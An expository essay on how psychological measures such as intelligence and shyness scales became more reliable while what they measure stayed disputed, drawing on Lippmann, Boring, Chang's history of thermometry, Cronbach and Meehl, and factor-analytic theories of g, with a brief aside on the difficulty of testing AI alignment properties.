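# Psychological constructs whose measures improved while their meaning stayed in dispute

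## What it means for repeated measurement to settle a concept

Psychologists measure attributes of people, such as intelligence, extraversion or depression, by scoring how they answer questions or perform tasks. An attribute of this kind is called a construct, which researchers infer from what people do because nobody can observe it directly. A measure, or scale, is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for turning the responses into a score. In a little more than a century, psychologists have developed far more measures and made them more consistent, but they still disagree about what many of the scores mean. The disagreement is nearly as old as the tests, and an early public debate about it ran in the American magazine *The New Republic* in 1922 and 1923.

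Popular writers had reported, based on the US Army's wartime testing of recruits, that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. In *The Mental Age Of Americans*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) called this nonsense and described how the French psychologist Alfred Binet had built the first intelligence scale. After trying for years to define intelligence, Binet gave up and turned to the practical task of telling "backward" schoolchildren in Paris from "normal" ones. He tried out puzzles on two hundred pupils. A puzzle became a test for a given age when about 65 percent of the children of that age could pass it, so the procedure didn't require a definition of intelligence.

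A week later, in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann compared the intelligence test with a foot rule and a pair of scales. People have learned to isolate length and weight wherever they occur, in soldiers or bricks or molecules, and anyone can check a ruler against the standard foot in Washington. The intelligence tester has no such standard. He guesses which abilities life requires, invents puzzles to match, and keeps the ones that the right share of children can solve. He can check whether the puzzles test intelligence only by comparing the results with those of other intelligence tests, which have no independent standard either. Lippmann's complaint was about what the number means, and two weeks later, in *The Abuse Of The Tests*, he allowed that the tests might help considerably in sorting pupils into school classes.

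### Boring's provisional definition

In June 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring argued in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that intelligence, as something measurable, must at first mean the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. He noted that he had written the article before Lippmann's latest series appeared, but it does meet the objection. The philosopher Gökhan Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, reads the definition as a deliberate limit on the term, which fits the text better than treating it as a silly definition, as psychology students often learn to do. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) defends it in earnest. Boring himself called the definition narrow, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, and meant it to hold only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend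 the definition." His article is an early statement of the hope that psychologists can begin with an instrument and learn what it measures from the observations they collect with it.

Boring began by observing that people who take the same intelligence test again get nearly the same score. Psychologists now call this reliability, the degree to which a measure gives consistent scores, whatever it measures. He also observed that people who take a different intelligence test come out in roughly the same order. He then relied on correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The correlation between height and weight is close to 1 if taller people are almost always heavier, about 0 if height gives no clue to weight, and negative if taller people are mostly lighter. Boring took a correlation of "60 percent" between an intelligence test and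 some other ability to mean that the ability consists of 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent something else. Statisticians would now square 0.6 instead and report that the two sets of scores share 36 percent of their variation. This figure does not show what the shared variation consists of.

The intelligence tests of the period were batteries of separate tests, such as arithmetic or verbal relations. According to Boring, the separate tests correlated less well with one another than one whole battery did with another. He explained this by supposing that each separate test draws partly on a special ability and partly on something common to them all. He thought that adding up the scores cancels out the special parts and leaves the "common factor", intelligence. Today, a factor is a variable that a statistician computes from a table of correlations to summarise what several measures share.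 The computation uses only the numbers, so it will yield a factor whether or not anything in the test-takers corresponds to it. Boring's step from the correlations to a shared capacity was therefore an inference.

Boring's answer to one objection shows how the plan can stall. Critics said that timed tests penalise people who work slowly and accurately. Boring replied that intelligence resembles power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so slow people have less of it, and their accuracy is a special ability that falls outside intelligence as the tests test it. He explained the low scores of some competent army surgeons in the same way. Here the definition determines in advance which observations bear on intelligence, rather than being extended by them, and a critic who regards slow, careful reasoning as a form of intelligence has no result to cite. Lippmann, in *The Future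 For The Tests*, had made a similar charge about the testers' neglect of early childhood: "What their footrule does not measure soon ceases to exist for them".

Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who had revised Binet's scale for American use, was Lippmann's main target and had answered his articles with ridicule in *The Great Conspiracy*. But in a 1937 passage that Akbay quotes, Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill conceded that their scale lacked "the equal units of a foot-rule". To construct equal units, they had to assume that intelligence follows the normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape, but checking that assumption would have required a scale that already had equal units. They compared themselves to someone trying to get over a fence by pulling on his own bootstraps.

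### How temperature became measurable

Researchers can escape this kind of circle. Investigators of heat once faced one, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang explains in an interview, The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. One way to check that mercury expands evenly as it warms is to plot its volume against the true temperature, but that requires a thermometer one already trusts. Another is to derive the expansion from a theory of heat, but nobody could establish such a theory without thermometers. Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) traces how investigators got out of the circle, and NYU's course notes on the book, *Inventing Temperature*, set out the stages.

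The earliest standard of temperature was bodily sensation, which is unreliable. If a person holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The next standard was the thermoscope, a glass device containing a fluid that expands when warmed. It ranks things as hotter or colder but gives no meaningful numbers. People had reason to trust it because it mostly matched what they felt, and they later trusted it over sensation because it gives a single reading for the lukewarm bucket. Under what Chang calls the principle of respect, a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to count as its successor, but it may override the old one in particular cases.

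Putting numbers on a thermometer required fixed points, phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. Early candidates included melting butter, deep cellars, blood heat and the hottest water that a still hand could bear. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another." Even the boiling point of water turned out to vary. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and then found that the water did not boil until 112.2°C. Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, and the steam point replaced the boiling point. The steam point was steady partly by luck, because the air contained dust and nobody had thought to filter it. In the early 1880s John Aitken showed that in dust-free air steam can also cool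 below its supposed fixed point without condensing.

Two fixed points pin down the ends of a scale and leave the middle open. Thermometers with different liquids, all set to 0 and 100 at the same two points, gave these readings in the same surroundings, according to the NYU notes on Chang's second chapter:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
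| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, setting aside the question of which liquid was right. Mercury thermometers failed the test. Where an air thermometer read 350°, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5° and in another 354°. Two air thermometers that held air at different densities stayed within 0.3 of a degree of each other up to about 340°. The test was strong because it required no theory of heat, but this also limited it, because agreement within a type does not establish that the type is correct. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost three degrees at around 320°. If several types had each passed but disagreed with one another, Regnault could not have used the test to choose among them.

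A theory that could correct the instruments came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. As the NYU notes on the fourth chapter recount, he defined temperature in 1848, and again in 1854, by way of an ideal heat engine, so that the definition no longer depended on mercury, air or any other substance. In the 1854 version the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat the engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

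T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Nobody can build that engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases cool on passing through a narrow opening and used the results to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the new scale. The error was about 0.4 of a degree at 300°. But their calculation used air-thermometer readings in place of the absolute temperatures it was supposed to find. In 1887, Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier dealt with this by treating the result as a first approximation, recalibrating the thermometer with it, and repeating the process.

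Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. *AI ethics in computational psychiatry* (Wiese and Friston, 2022) quotes his definition of it as a process in which people create "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to come closer to certain epistemic goals. The NYU notes on Chang's later chapters separate two kinds of progress. In enrichment, a later stage adds something to an earlier one, as numbers did to the thermoscope's ranking. In self-correction, inquiry relies on a standard and ends up changing it. Chang's example is using his scratched glasses to see the scratches on those same glasses.

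The term comes from mathematics, where repeated approximation follows a fixed rule, but in the interview Chang stresses that science has no such rule, and that none led from the thermoscope to the numbered thermometer. For him, convergence means a stability that others can build on, which need not be the truth, and some lines of inquiry, such as alchemy's search for gold, fail. On this account Boring was entitled to his provisional definition, since everyone has to start somewhere. Boring explained how to attach new facts to the test score, by correlating it with other things, but he named no finding that would lead a psychologist to change the test. Philosophers dispute whether psychology could repeat the success of temperature measurement. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* holds that researchers can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life.

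### Three kinds of convergence

When a measurement converges, as in thermometry, it helps to distinguish three outcomes rather than treat convergence as a single event. Convergence of instruments means that researchers settle on a small number of measures. Convergence of scores means that different measures rank people or things alike. Convergence of interpretation means that researchers agree on what the scores denote. This division is new here and does not come from Chang or the literature on testing.

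Instruments, scores, and interpretations can each converge without the other two. Teachers across a school system may all use the same letter grades, yet rank the same essays differently and disagree about whether a grade stands for effort or mastery, so only the instrument has converged. In university league tables, only the scores have converged when much the same institutions appear near the top but every publisher uses its own formula and readers disagree about whether a high place reflects good teaching or long-held wealth. Step counters show convergence only in interpretation, because everyone knows what a step is, but there are many rival devices, and two of them can give opposite answers about which of two people walked more.

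In the history of heat, too, measurements agreed in some respects before investigators agreed on what heat was. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers put the five states in the table above in the same order, though they differed by as much as 24 degrees in the middle, while investigators were still arguing about whether heat was a substance or a motion. Regnault had settled on the air thermometer for high temperatures by 1847, a year before Thomson's first definition. A high correlation between two intelligence tests means that their scores converge. Lippmann's point that testers could check a test only against other tests amounts to the claim that such agreement, on its own, does not show what the scores mean.

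AI safety researchers now face a version of Boring's choice because they are building tests for alignment concepts. These are properties they want to detect or produce in a model, such as honesty, goal-directedness or corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction from people). Arguments over definitions can wait if better tests will eventually settle what these words mean. But if tests can become consistent and popular without settling it, a model could score well on every available test of honesty while its developers remain unsure whether it is honest.

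## How psychologists refine a measure, and what each step leaves open

Boring hoped that psychologists could start with a test and find out afterwards what it measured. They have since developed a routine for doing this, which is much the same for ability tests, personality questionnaires and symptom checklists. The researcher defines the construct, writes items, drops the weak ones, checks reliability, runs a factor analysis, correlates the measure with other measures, and revises it. Suppose a psychologist wants to build a questionnaire for shyness.

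### From a definition to a reliable score

The psychologist begins with an everyday word and needs a written definition. "Shy" can describe someone who fears what other people will think or someone who prefers to be alone, and a person can be one without being the other. A psychologist who defines shyness as the fear is deciding how to use the word, without yet drawing on any data. Researchers often leave the definition vague. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, cite reviews that found poor definitions of giftedness, charisma and control. They also report that the correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranged from −0.44 to −0.19 depending on the scale.

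Psychologists next write the items, such as "I dread talking to strangers", which people answer on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The items are meant to sample the behaviour that the definition covers. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who set out the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, noted that such sampling shows what a test measures only if people already accept the pool of possible items as defining the attribute. The form of an item also affects the answers. On one reasoning test they mention, scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question was about.

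The psychologist then gives the draft to a few hundred people, checks how well each item correlates with the total of the others, and removes the items that correlate weakly, which leaves a shorter and more uniform list. This procedure relies on most of the draft items already measuring the right thing, because each item has to agree with the majority to be kept. If twelve of twenty draft items happen to be about liking solitude, the items about fear will tend to drop out, leaving a good scale for something the definition excluded. The psychologist also has a lot of freedom in choosing which items to keep. Flake and Fried point out that ten items allow 1,023 different sum scores, one for every subset that contains at least one item (2¹⁰ − 1).

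Next, the psychologist checks reliability. Classical test theory, the standard mathematical treatment of test scores, splits each score into a true score and random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores. Despite its name, a true score is the score a person can be expected to get on this particular test, as Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay (2025) explain in *Measuring Constructs*. People have true scores on a shyness questionnaire even if its items are about solitude.

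Psychologists usually estimate reliability from a single sitting, using Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If items correlate at 0.3 on average, ten of them give an alpha of 0.81 and twenty give 0.90. Adding items of the same kind makes the scores more consistent, but the psychologist learns nothing new about what the items measure. Five close paraphrases of one question that correlate at 0.7 give an even higher alpha of 0.92, though they cover less of shyness than the ten varied items. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may lower validity, and that correlations among items support an interpretation only if the theory of the trait calls for them.

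A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures a single thing. A scale might have ten items about fear of strangers and ten about liking solitude, with items correlating at 0.6 within each set and at zero across the two sets. The average correlation over all 190 pairs would be 0.28, which gives an alpha of 0.89. Most researchers would accept that alpha, even though the scale adds together two unrelated traits.

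### Factor analysis and two readings of a factor

Factor analysis would expose that mixture. The psychologist puts in the table of correlations among the items and gets out one or more factors, with a loading for each item, which in the one-factor case is the item's correlation with the factor. In the simplest version, the one-factor model, each person's standardised answer to item i is the loading times the factor, plus a remainder that belongs to that item alone:

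xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

The remainders are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another, so two items can correlate only through F. The correlation between them is then the product of their loadings:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

Four shyness items with loadings from 0.8 down to 0.5 would give this table:

| Item | Loading | Strangers | Meetings | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to strangers | 0.8 | | | |
| Speaking in meetings | 0.7 | 0.56 | | |
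| Going to parties | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Making phone calls | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In practice the psychologist works backwards, from the correlations to the loadings. The model requires the six correlations to satisfy 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42, and real data may depart from this pattern by more than chance allows. The psychologist then needs a second factor or a different model, and personality researchers have long disputed which factor solution to choose. This step therefore tests whether one variable is enough to account for the correlations, but it doesn't show what that variable is.

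*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) examines data from tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each with verbal and pictorial items. By one estimate, a general factor accounted for 61 percent of the systematic variation, the verbal or pictorial format for about 21 percent, and the difference between mechanical and electrical content for about 11 percent. The general factor might reflect competence that people had picked up in workshops, the multiple-choice format that all the tests shared, or differences in how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske said it could not be interpreted without adding methods that differed more and traits that were more independent.

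A further question is what a factor is. On the reflective reading, it stands for something that causes the scores. Hoyle and colleagues give the example of a mercury thermometer, a digital thermometer and people's own judgements of how warm a room is. All three vary together because they depend on the room's temperature, and if the temperature stays fixed, the correlations among them vanish. On the formative reading, the score is only an index computed from the items. Questionnaires on life stress ask whether someone has recently divorced, changed jobs or lost a relative. These events need not share a cause, or even correlate, and the total is just a count of them. Peterson's *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences* gives another example, socio-economic status, which depends on education and income and does not produce them.

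A shyness total is the same number on either reading, but the readings have different implications for treatment and for changing the items. If a fear causes the answers, a treatment that reduces the fear should lower the answers to all the items, especially those with high loadings, and the psychologist can replace one good item with another without changing what the scale measures. If the total is an index, the items define shyness, so removing one changes what shyness means, just as leaving out income would change what socio-economic status means.

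A good statistical fit doesn't show which of these readings is right. According to Hoyle and colleagues, the same standard model for yes-or-no items follows from at least three hypotheses: a common cause produces the answers, the items are a sample from an endless pool, or the items all influence one another. The rival explanations of g, the general factor in intelligence tests, include versions of all three. Even whether a high alpha is desirable depends on which hypothesis is right. If the items influence one another, a low alpha may mean only that those influences are weak, and a psychologist would be wrong to rewrite the questions to raise it.

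Researchers can also fit a reflective model without believing in the factor. Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychologist and philosopher of measurement, and two colleagues argued in 2003 that choosing such a model commits researchers to the factor's existence. Peterson sides with the philosopher Hood, who replied that researchers can propose and test a hypothesis while staying agnostic about whether the entities in it exist. Peterson goes further and denies that researchers must assume data could ever justify believing in those entities, because rival models can fit the same data. If Peterson is right, readers can't tell from a published factor analysis whether the researchers think the factor is real.

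### Agreement with other measures

After comparing the questionnaire with itself, the psychologist compares it with other measures. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between different methods is called convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske argued that a researcher who claims to have found a new trait also needs discriminant evidence, which is a low correlation with measures of other traits.

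In Campbell and Fiske's method, the researcher measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. One of their earliest examples came from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey. Classmates rated each child's honesty, and the child also took a word-association test scored for honesty. The two measures correlated at only 0.12. The classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy and at 0.78 with their ratings of school drive, almost as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings themselves, 0.80. The word-association test had a reliability of only 0.38, which explains part of the disagreement, but the usual correction for unreliability would only raise 0.12 to about 0.22. The classmates' honesty ratings therefore seem to reflect a general good opinion of the child more than honesty in particular. A researcher who had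 only the classmates' ratings could have missed this, because they looked like a consistent measure of honesty.

A construct can also fail because its measures correlate too highly with measures of something else. In Robert Thorndike's 1936 data, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. On that evidence, there was no separate social intelligence for the subtests to measure.

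Campbell and Fiske found that the effect of the method usually exceeded the effect of the trait. They said they hadn't sought out bad examples, but admitted that their examples included few of the classic successes of psychological testing. The results were better in a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who were rated on 22 traits by assessment staff, by teammates who had lived with them for six days, and by themselves. For thirteen traits, one group's ratings correlated clearly more with another group's ratings of the same trait than with that group's ratings of other traits, whichever two groups were compared. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46 for assertiveness but only 0.14 for "unshakable poise". Campbell and Fiske judged a sample of these results typical of the best that psychologists could then do with personality ratings.

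This is a much harder test than alpha, and a measure that passes it has achieved convergence of scores. But the researcher has to decide beforehand which part of the score is the trait and which part is the method. Campbell and Fiske noted that one tester's unwanted response habit, such as a tendency to agree with everything, may be the trait another tester wants to measure. They also swapped the traits and methods in Thorndike's table, and the new arrangement gave some support to comprehension and vocabulary as traits. And when two methods agree, both may be measuring something other than the named trait. Trainees and their teammates, for example, could both have based their ratings of assertiveness on how much each person talked.

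### Revising the test or the theory

Cronbach and Meehl connect results like these to a meaning through the nomological network, the set of laws that relate constructs to one another and to observations. They hold that explaining what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and that a construct has no place in science unless some of those laws involve something observable.

They illustrated the method with an invented test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Researchers can use that correlation to predict sweating without knowing what the test measures. But if somebody claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider other interpretations, such as academic ambition. Suppose the test also correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and at 0.68 with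 an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition now looks unlikely. Researchers can narrow down what a test measures in this way, but they can eliminate only interpretations that somebody has thought of and that lead to different predictions.

When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory about the construct may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed. Cronbach and Meehl left the choice between the first two explanations to the researcher's judgement and called it a gamble. They allowed a researcher who trusts the test to change the theory, for instance by splitting anxiety into two types, as long as new data then support the change. But they also said that changing the theory in effect redefines the construct. A psychologist can therefore make the test and theory agree by changing what the word means, and a critic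 who was using the old meaning will not feel that their objection has been answered.

Some changes of this kind are real discoveries. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a researcher who tries seven subtests of intelligence and finds that only four, all heavily dependent on words or schooling, correlate with one another. The researcher concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a puzzle with coloured blocks, with the instructions mimed, loads heavily on the same factor. This finding, of a kind Boring had not named, casts doubt on the verbal interpretation.

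Cronbach and Meehl compared the process to the way the thermometer displaced the sense of touch. They described it as a success using the image of bootstraps, which Terman and Merrill had used to admit that they were stuck. Binet's scale, they said, had followed the same course. Psychologists first trusted it because it agreed with teachers, but if three teachers now call a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists believe the test and ask what misled the teachers. The parallel is incomplete, because their account of the thermometer ends with the kinetic theory of heat, which explains why mercury expands, and they describe no such stage for the Binet scale.

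### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists dispute what a score means, and partly also what would settle the question. Cronbach and Meehl thought researchers would settle it gradually, by filling in the network of laws that involve the construct. They wrote that "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is", and that we will be able to say once we know all the laws involving it. Users of the test must also accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the second that a test is valid and the first that it isn't.

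Critics of this account say that psychologists don't have the laws it requires. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends it but quotes Borsboom's objection that few if any psychological terms get an unambiguous meaning this way. Freiesleben replies that the fault lies in the thin networks psychologists have built. Dozens of tests are hard to give to the same people but easy to give to the same language models, which are his subject. That would supply more correlations, though a long list of them can still be hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl described a scale for "psychopathic deviate" on which both professional actors and hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored high. Experienced clinicians could predict such results from a rough theory, which counts in the scale's favour, but Cronbach and Meehl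 doubted that anyone could write a single description of behaviour that fit both groups.

Samuel Messick in 1989, and later Michael Kane, shifted the question of validity from the construct to the inferences people draw from scores. In their view, a particular reading of a score for a particular purpose is valid to the degree that evidence and argument support it. A college that uses the shyness questionnaire to offer students a course in public speaking needs a different argument from an employer that uses it to turn down applicants. The American professional standards for testing adopt a definition of this kind, and Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, counts that consensus as real progress after a century of disagreement. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the definition merges two incompatible concerns, what a score means and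 whether a given use of it is justified. Shepard considers combining the two a strength.

*Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) raises a deeper objection for the question of meaning, using the example of phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. The chemists had measurements and evidence for their interpretation, so it would seem to have been valid by Kane's standard, yet there is no phlogiston. Kane thinks talk of truth seems hollow in many testing situations, including most high-stakes ones. That is a fair answer for a college that has to place its students by September, but a poor one for somebody who wants to know whether shyness is one thing or two. As Freiesleben notes, Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them.

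*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much shorter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. To settle what the shyness questionnaire measures, a psychologist would have to show that such a fear exists and explain how differences in it lead people to tick different boxes. Under this definition, no test can be valid for measuring phlogiston, because phlogiston doesn't exist. Nobody measures socio-economic status in this sense either, though one can compute an index of it.

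Nobody can inspect the attribute apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Freiesleben argues that inferring its existence from patterns of behaviour takes especially strong evidence, which those who hold the causal account must provide. Defenders of that account can reply that whether a test is valid and how anyone could find out are separate questions, and that a definition isn't wrong because it is hard to satisfy. I find no logical flaw in that reply, but it leaves psychologists with a standard they can seldom show they have met.

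 Borsboom (2006) himself wrote that psychology lacks theories strong enough to motivate the structure of its statistical models.

Under all three accounts, settling what a score means takes more than a high alpha, a well-fitting factor or a strong correlation with another test. One account requires a network of laws, another an argument for a particular use, and the third a causal explanation.

### How often researchers provide the evidence

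Many published studies report little evidence of validity of any kind, so these disputes don't arise. Flake and Fried introduced the term "questionable measurement practices" for decisions that raise doubts about the validity of a study's measures, and so about its conclusions. Examples include using a scale without saying where it came from, or changing its items or scoring without giving a reason. The cause may be ignorance, negligence or an intention to mislead, and readers often can't tell which.

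They collected the results of several audits:

| What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Measures in seven journals of health education and behaviour (2014) | Between 40 and 93 percent lacked validity evidence |
| 356 uses of measures in research on emotion (2017) | 69 percent referred to no earlier research or systematic development |
| 433 scales in a leading journal of personality and social psychology (2017) | 40 percent had no stated source, and 19 percent no stated number of items |
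| 43 scales in Many Labs 2, a large replication project (2020) | 34 appeared to be improvised, with no supporting validity evidence |

The audit of the personality and social psychology journal also found 18 measures that researchers had made by merging two separate measures. They used alpha to justify the mergers, but alpha can be high for a mixture of unrelated traits, as the example of fear and solitude shows. Researchers are often just as lax about scoring. Across 130 publications, they scored one laboratory task for aggression in more than 150 ways.

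These audits cover emotion, health education, and social and personality psychology, so they don't show how carefully publishers validate the large intelligence batteries. Flake and Fried report that when researchers tested commonly used measures on new data, the ones with less published validity evidence were also less likely to show strong evidence of construct validity, though a missing citation doesn't prove that a scale is bad. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack concludes that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a nomological network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

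## Intelligence: one pattern of correlations, several explanations

The refinement routine has its best chance of success in intelligence testing, because psychologists have more than a century of data and a central finding that many studies have replicated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests are as different as vocabulary, mental arithmetic and fitting shapes together. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. The correlation between two cognitive tests averages about 0.30, according to a large survey cited in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025).

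The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904, after comparing tests of sensory discrimination with estimates of people's intelligence. He concluded that one general factor, which he later named g, plays a part in all mental work, and that each task also requires its own specific ability. By 1927 he had added group factors, because tests that share a feature such as speed or the use of numbers correlate more highly with one another than with other tests (Urbina and Dillon, *Intelligence*, 2024). The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in intelligence test scores, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, 2021).

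Hardly anyone disputes the correlations, but psychologists have explained them in at least four ways. Three tests that each correlate at 0.5 with the other two are enough to show how the explanations work and why it is hard to choose among them.

### One common cause

Spearman interpreted g reflectively, as a real cause of test scores. In this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on g, so three tests with loadings of 0.707 all correlate with one another at 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5. Half of the variation in each test comes from g, and the other half is specific to that test.

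The model leaves open what g is. Spearman thought of it as "mental energy", but Sternberg (2022) remarks in *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* that it was never very clear what this energy was. Later candidates include mental processing speed, the capacity of working memory (which holds information in mind while a person uses it), control of attention, and the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

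Researchers have looked for the cause by correlating intelligence scores with simpler measurements. One is inspection time, the briefest glimpse from which a person can reliably tell which of two lines is longer. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998) report in *Human Abilities* that it correlates with IQ at about 0.4. Two studies found a similar correlation for the speed at which nerves in the arm conduct signals, but a later attempt failed to repeat the result. A correlation of 0.4 leaves 84 percent of the variation in IQ unexplained. Sternberg adds that so many measures now correlate with intelligence scores that a correlation can't show which of them is basic.

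### A sample of many small processes

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, later Spearman's long-standing opponent, showed that a general factor can appear where there is no general ability. He supposed that the mind contains a very large number of elementary processes, or "bonds", and that each test uses a sample of them. In this model, two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 independent processes, all equally variable, and each test draws a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250. If a score is the sum of the processes a test draws on, the correlation is the number of shared processes divided by the number in each test, 250/500, or 0.5. When two tests draw different proportions of the pool, p₁ and p₂, the expected correlation is:

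r = √(p₁p₂)

A factor analysis of three of these tests would yield one factor with loadings of 0.707, just as it would if g had caused the scores. Ten such tests would still correlate with each other at 0.5, even though only about one process in a thousand would enter all ten, so the correlations don't depend on a core set of processes that every test requires.

Thomson never specified what the bonds were, so nobody could work out which ones a given test required. His theory also failed to explain why similar tests, such as verbal ones, form a cluster. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016 to address both problems. Using research on working memory, they distinguish processes of executive attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a habitual response, from processes that handle only one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Many kinds of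 tests require executive processes, though no single process is needed for every item. Two verbal tests correlate especially highly because they share verbal processes as well as executive ones.

Kovacs and Conway also made an assumption about how the processes combine. Within one domain, a strong process can make up for a weak one, but strength in one domain can't make up for weakness in another. For a puzzle that requires attention and spatial skill, the probability of a correct answer is therefore a product:

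P(correct) = P(executive part) × P(spatial part)

Each term rises along an S-shaped curve with the person's abilities in that domain. Someone with a 0.5 chance of passing the executive part of the puzzle and a 0.9 chance of passing the spatial part has a 0.45 chance of solving it, and perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 0.5. Weak attention can limit performance on many tests in this way. In this theory, g is formative, meaning that it is an index computed from overlapping abilities and not itself an ability, as memory is.

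### Separate abilities in a hierarchy

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone started from the clusters and developed methods for extracting several factors from a table of correlations. He identified about twelve "primary mental abilities", seven of which turned up repeatedly in people of different ages: verbal comprehension, word fluency, arithmetic, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and general reasoning. A person could then have a profile of abilities instead of a single level of intelligence.

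But the group factors also correlate with one another, so they have a general factor of their own, which is again g. Suppose that verbal, spatial and memory tests each correlate at 0.6 within their own group and at 0.3 with tests from the other groups. The three group factors then correlate at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and a factor analysis of those three correlations yields a general factor above them. As in the three-test example, common cause, overlapping processes and mutual help are all still possible explanations, this time of why the abilities correlate.

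The leading arrangement today is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. *Beyond Simple Averaging* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having the general factor, g, at the top, 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Horn himself rejected the general factor, which he regarded as a mixture of distinct abilities. Weber and colleagues, like many psychologists, call the hierarchy a theory. Conway and colleagues consider it an excellent model of how the scores correlate but deny that it is a psychological theory. Their objection seems right, since the hierarchy sorts abilities without describing the steps people take to solve a problem.

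A classification of mental abilities can also look better supported than it is. In the mid-twentieth century J. P. Guilford divided the intellect into 120 abilities, a number he eventually raised to 180. Sternberg reports that when critics tried Guilford's method of fitting factors, random data fitted Guilford's theory well and random theories fitted his data equally well. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy has much better support, but its good fit does not show what causes the pattern of correlations.

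### Abilities that help one another grow

A fourth explanation, mutualism, dates from 2006. Han van der Maas, a Dutch psychologist, and his colleagues proposed that abilities begin separately and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to learn to reason, for example, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) set out the mathematics in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. They adapted an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

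dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ its growth rate and Kᵢ the limit it would reach alone. The first term gives S-shaped growth that levels off at Kᵢ. The second adds the help from every other ability j, with the strength set by the coupling Mᵢⱼ. Genes and environment together determine each limit. The limits are uncorrelated across abilities, so no single source makes some people better at everything.

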